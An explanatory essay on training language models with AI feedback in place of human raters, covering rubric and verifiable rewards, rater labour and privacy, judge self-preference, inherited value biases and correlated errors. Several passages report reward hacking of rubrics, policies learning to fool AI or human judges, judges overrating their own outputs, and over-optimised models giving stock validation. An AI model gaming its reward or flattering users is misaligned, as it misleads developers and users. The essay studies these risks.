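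Models can also draft the criteria. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a model receives a question and a reference answer, then lists what a good answer must contain and which mistakes it should avoid. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), several leading models mark each answer, and the median mark becomes the label used to train the judge. If a developer combined these methods, people could end up doing little beyond supplying questions and reference answers.

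Some tasks need neither a human nor an AI judge. *K2-Think* (2025) trained a model on nearly 92,000 problems with checkable answers, in mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation and tables. The model attempts a problem, and a program compares its answer with the stored one or runs tests on its code. The developers present this as simpler and cheaper than RLHF, though someone still has to write the problems and test cases.

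Rubrics, like reward models, only approximate what the developer wants. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that rubrics can become easier to exploit as the policy adapts to them.

### What happens to the work

Exposure to disturbing text is the harm that AI feedback most clearly reduces. A person taking two minutes to compare each pair of answers that Anthropic's AI judge labelled would have needed about 6,100 hours. Bai and colleagues also hoped their method would reduce the "rather unsavory work" of coaxing harmful answers out of a model, but their experiment relied on tens of thousands of prompts that crowd workers had written for that purpose.

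Low-paid ranking work can shrink too, but there is little sign that spending on human data has fallen overall. 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* ("The AI 'data factory' behind OpenAI and Anthropic"), relays a report by The Information on Mercor's finances. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build foundation models. It pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, which would be roughly $410 million in those six months. According to the article, the half-year revenue was 70% higher than a year earlier and also exceeded the total for 2025. Both can be true only if revenue fell in the second half of 2025, so the growth rate is doubtful.

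In November Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, its chief executive, Foody (2026), wrote that demand for specialised knowledge "compounds" as models become more capable. Foody has an interest in saying so because he sells access to that knowledge, but Mercor does seem to be acting on the belief. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that the company plans to open an office in Asia in 2027 and wants Chinese developers as clients.

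Mercor's revenue doesn't show how many hours people work across the industry, because the company may have taken business from competitors, or its clients may be buying fewer hours at higher rates. Mercor is also preparing for less human feedback. In July it announced the purchase of Deeptune, a start-up that designs simulated software environments where models learn by attempting tasks. Mercor expects foundation-model companies to provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030.

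Much of the remaining human work is writing ideal answers and marking schemes, but people still rate outputs. After Mercor cancelled Katya's first project, her next one involved judging how well a chatbot had followed instructions and whether its tone was appropriate, according to 科技迷M. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model, also has a section on crowd workers.

### Whose data and whose objective

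When a company replaces a rater with a model, it no longer has to record that person's choices, check their passport or photograph their screen. This benefits only the people companies no longer hire. Those they still hire can be monitored, as when Katya had to install monitoring software to write marking criteria.

Users gain less, because an AI judge still needs prompts, and these can come from private chats. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists user data among its sources. Many of the conversations Katya judged seemed to come from people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising their English. With an AI judge, no contractor would have had to read them, which would have improved privacy, but the developer would still have stored them and could have trained on them.

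The public can also learn more about a developer's intentions from published principles than from a hundred thousand private comparisons. But the principles don't show, for example, how much weight the AI judge gives to politeness when it conflicts with accuracy.

The judge's written reasoning is an imperfect guide to that weighting. Bai and colleagues found that their model's criticisms of its own answers were often inaccurate or overstated, yet the rewritten answers were generally less harmful. In large models, asking for a rewrite without a criticism first made almost no difference to the harmlessness scores. An auditor who read only the criticisms could easily have misunderstood why the answers improved.

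### How AI judges differ from people

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared the verdicts of five AI judges with human verdicts on 5,003 items, each pairing a text with one criterion. Three of the judges were inexpensive language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. The other two, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, were "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no explanation.

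Seven of the nine sets of texts mostly used criteria with several levels, such as a scale of quality. On all seven, the judges agreed with each other more than with the human labels. On a set of chatbot replies, for example, agreement was 0.66 among Jev and the language models but 0.31 between them and people, where 1 is perfect agreement. A rule that gave every reply the same marks would have matched the human labels 60% of the time, more often than any of those four judges did.

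Human raters also disagree with one another. Six of these sets had several human raters, and on four of them the AI judges agreed with the average human label slightly better than individual raters agreed with the average of the other raters. The AI judges also worked from the researchers' wording of the criteria rather than the human raters' instructions, which could explain some of their disagreement with the human raters.

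AI judges also tend to favour long answers. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that their scores rose with length. Human raters have the same bias, so replacing them with AI doesn't remove it. The study also compared AI scores with human ones and found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers, while Llama 3 8B underrated its own on faithfulness.

Written criteria do not prevent this favouritism, even when they are objective. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested 12 judges on criteria that a program could check, such as using no commas or passing a software test, and counted how often each judge passed outputs that had failed. GPT-5 wrongly passed its own failing code 20 times as often as failing code from unrelated models. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the ratio was about 1.8.

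GPT-5 was nevertheless the most accurate judge of code, with 97% of its verdicts correct. A model that misunderstands a problem when writing a program may misunderstand it again when judging the program, which would look like favouritism. On the instruction-following test, only two of the 12 judges showed a statistically significant bias in their own favour.

The bias was worse when judges compared two answers directly than when they checked criteria, which is worrying for preference data made by models. The bias changed models' scores by up to 10 points on a set of medical conversations with more subjective criteria. A majority vote of five judges from different model families reduced the bias on the instruction-following test but did not eliminate it.

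### Values from the pretrained model

Reward models can also get values from the language model they are built on. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten leading open reward models, some based on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma. Each reward model scored every token in its vocabulary as the answer to 54 variations of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

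Reward models built on Llama gave relatively high ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", while those built on Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. In earlier work, two reward models from the same developer were trained on the same preference data, yet one gave its highest score to "Freedom" and the other to "Love". The Llama and Gemma language models showed the same contrast before they became reward models.

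To test the cause, the team trained new reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma with identical data and settings. The gap between them was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. More preference data reduced the gap, but offsetting it took about 100,000 comparisons or more, over twice as many as NVIDIA's open dataset contains. Reward models based on Qwen, a Chinese model family, still differed from both after 100,000 comparisons.

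Another team's reward models showed a striking gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, but the team's training method was designed to preserve some of the original model's abilities and may have preserved its values too. The evidence is also mostly about single words, and a high score for "Freedom" is weak evidence of what advice a chatbot would give someone thinking of leaving a family business.

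This bias also appears in ordinary reward models, so it can arise without replacing human raters. Preference data narrowed the gap in these experiments, but comparisons generated by a model may also carry that model's values, and adding more of them could reinforce a bias instead of correcting it.

### Older machine-made labels

Researchers were training models on machine-made labels long before chatbots. In self-training, they trained a classifier on a small set of human labels, used it to label many more items, and trained again on the labels it was most confident about. This saved a lot of work, but if the classifier was confident about a wrong label, the next round of training could treat that label as correct.

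AI feedback carries the same risk but is harder to safeguard, because there is no undisputed set of correct answers for testing a judge that applies a principle about kindness. Training also optimises the policy against the judge's verdicts, including the mistaken ones.

Learning from another model can still work well. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) trained the larger model in each of 12 pairs on labels from the smaller one. The larger model gained more on tasks where the two differed more, presumably because the smaller model knew things the larger one did not. But the researchers also found that models' mistakes became more alike as their abilities improved, which leaves fewer differences to learn from.

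### Cheap verdicts and shared mistakes

One argument for AI judges is that they cost less than human raters. Rao and Callison-Burch spent about $20 marking all 5,003 items with the Google model, the most expensive of the three language models. At the average wage of Google's generalist raters, that would pay for about 70 minutes of human work. An AI judge also doesn't get tired, and a developer can change a principle and relabel everything overnight. Auditing is easier in some ways too, because an auditor with access can submit the same pair of answers a thousand times, reword the principle, or swap the order of the answers, which nobody could do with a human rater.

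The main technical objection is that AI judges make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. Rao and Callison-Burch found a related problem in newer models. When Jev was most confident in a wrong verdict, the language models they tested gave the same verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% if their errors had been independent.

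Shared mistakes make a panel of judges much less useful. Suppose each of five judges is wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority is wrong only when at least three err together:

$$10(0.2)^3(0.8)^2 + 5(0.2)^4(0.8) + (0.2)^5 \approx 0.058.$$

If all five judges give the same verdict on half of the items and err independently on the other half, the majority is wrong 12.9% of the time, more than twice as often as when they err independently on every item. If they always agree, five judges are no more accurate than one.

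A judge without an answer key also tends to pass answers that repeat its own mistakes and fail answers that correct them. Kim and colleagues found that judges overestimated models less accurate than themselves and underestimated more accurate ones. Goel and colleagues tested nine judges on answers from 39 models and found that the judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct but 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% to 41%). If such a judge supplies the reward, training can steer the policy away from correct answers.

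Critics also object that nobody is accountable for an AI judge's mistakes. This is only partly persuasive, because accountability for human raters' mistakes was also unclear. OpenAI and Google both said contractors were responsible for their workers' conditions. A company that chooses the AI judge and writes its principles has fewer people to shift blame onto.

But human raters can also tell outsiders about bad instructions. One of Google's raters, for example, revealed that managers had told raters to ask Gemini when they were unsure. An AI judge given equally bad instructions would follow them without telling anyone. Bai and colleagues acknowledge a related danger, that using less human feedback makes it easier to release systems that people have not thoroughly observed.

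AI feedback is therefore a reasonable choice for judgements that a developer can regularly check against independent ones. Adding more AI judges is a poor substitute for that check. A better check is to have people with enough time and knowledge label a random sample of comparisons without seeing the AI verdicts. People would still rank some comparisons, but far fewer, and the money saved could pay them well.

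### Which harms depend on human ranking

Hiring fewer human raters most directly reduces the harms to raters themselves, who may have to read disturbing answers, earn too little for comparing them, and be monitored while they work. People who write prompts and marking schemes can still face similar conditions. AI feedback also removes errors caused by a rater's haste, strain or personal prejudice, but the AI judge may have prejudices too, as the dialect experiments found. If no people supply the reward, training can't teach a policy to fool hurried raters, but it can still teach the policy to fool the AI judge unless an automatic check covers everything that matters.

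Replacing human raters with an AI judge does not remove the risks of using private chats, memorising training text or learning the biases of web text, because none of these depends on human ranking. The training objective can also stay hidden, since a developer can keep its judge as secret as its raters' instructions. A single judge may represent minority views worse than a pool of raters does, and a small penalty weight will magnify the judge's mild preferences just as it magnifies those of raters.

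Over-optimisation also occurs with AI feedback. When Bai and colleagues trained their models for too long, some began to answer hostile prompts with stock reassurance, telling users "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspected that exhausted raters might teach chatbots this kind of unconditional validation. Human raters may have contributed to it in Bai and colleagues' models, since they supplied the helpfulness comparisons, but a model, which cannot tire, judged harmfulness.
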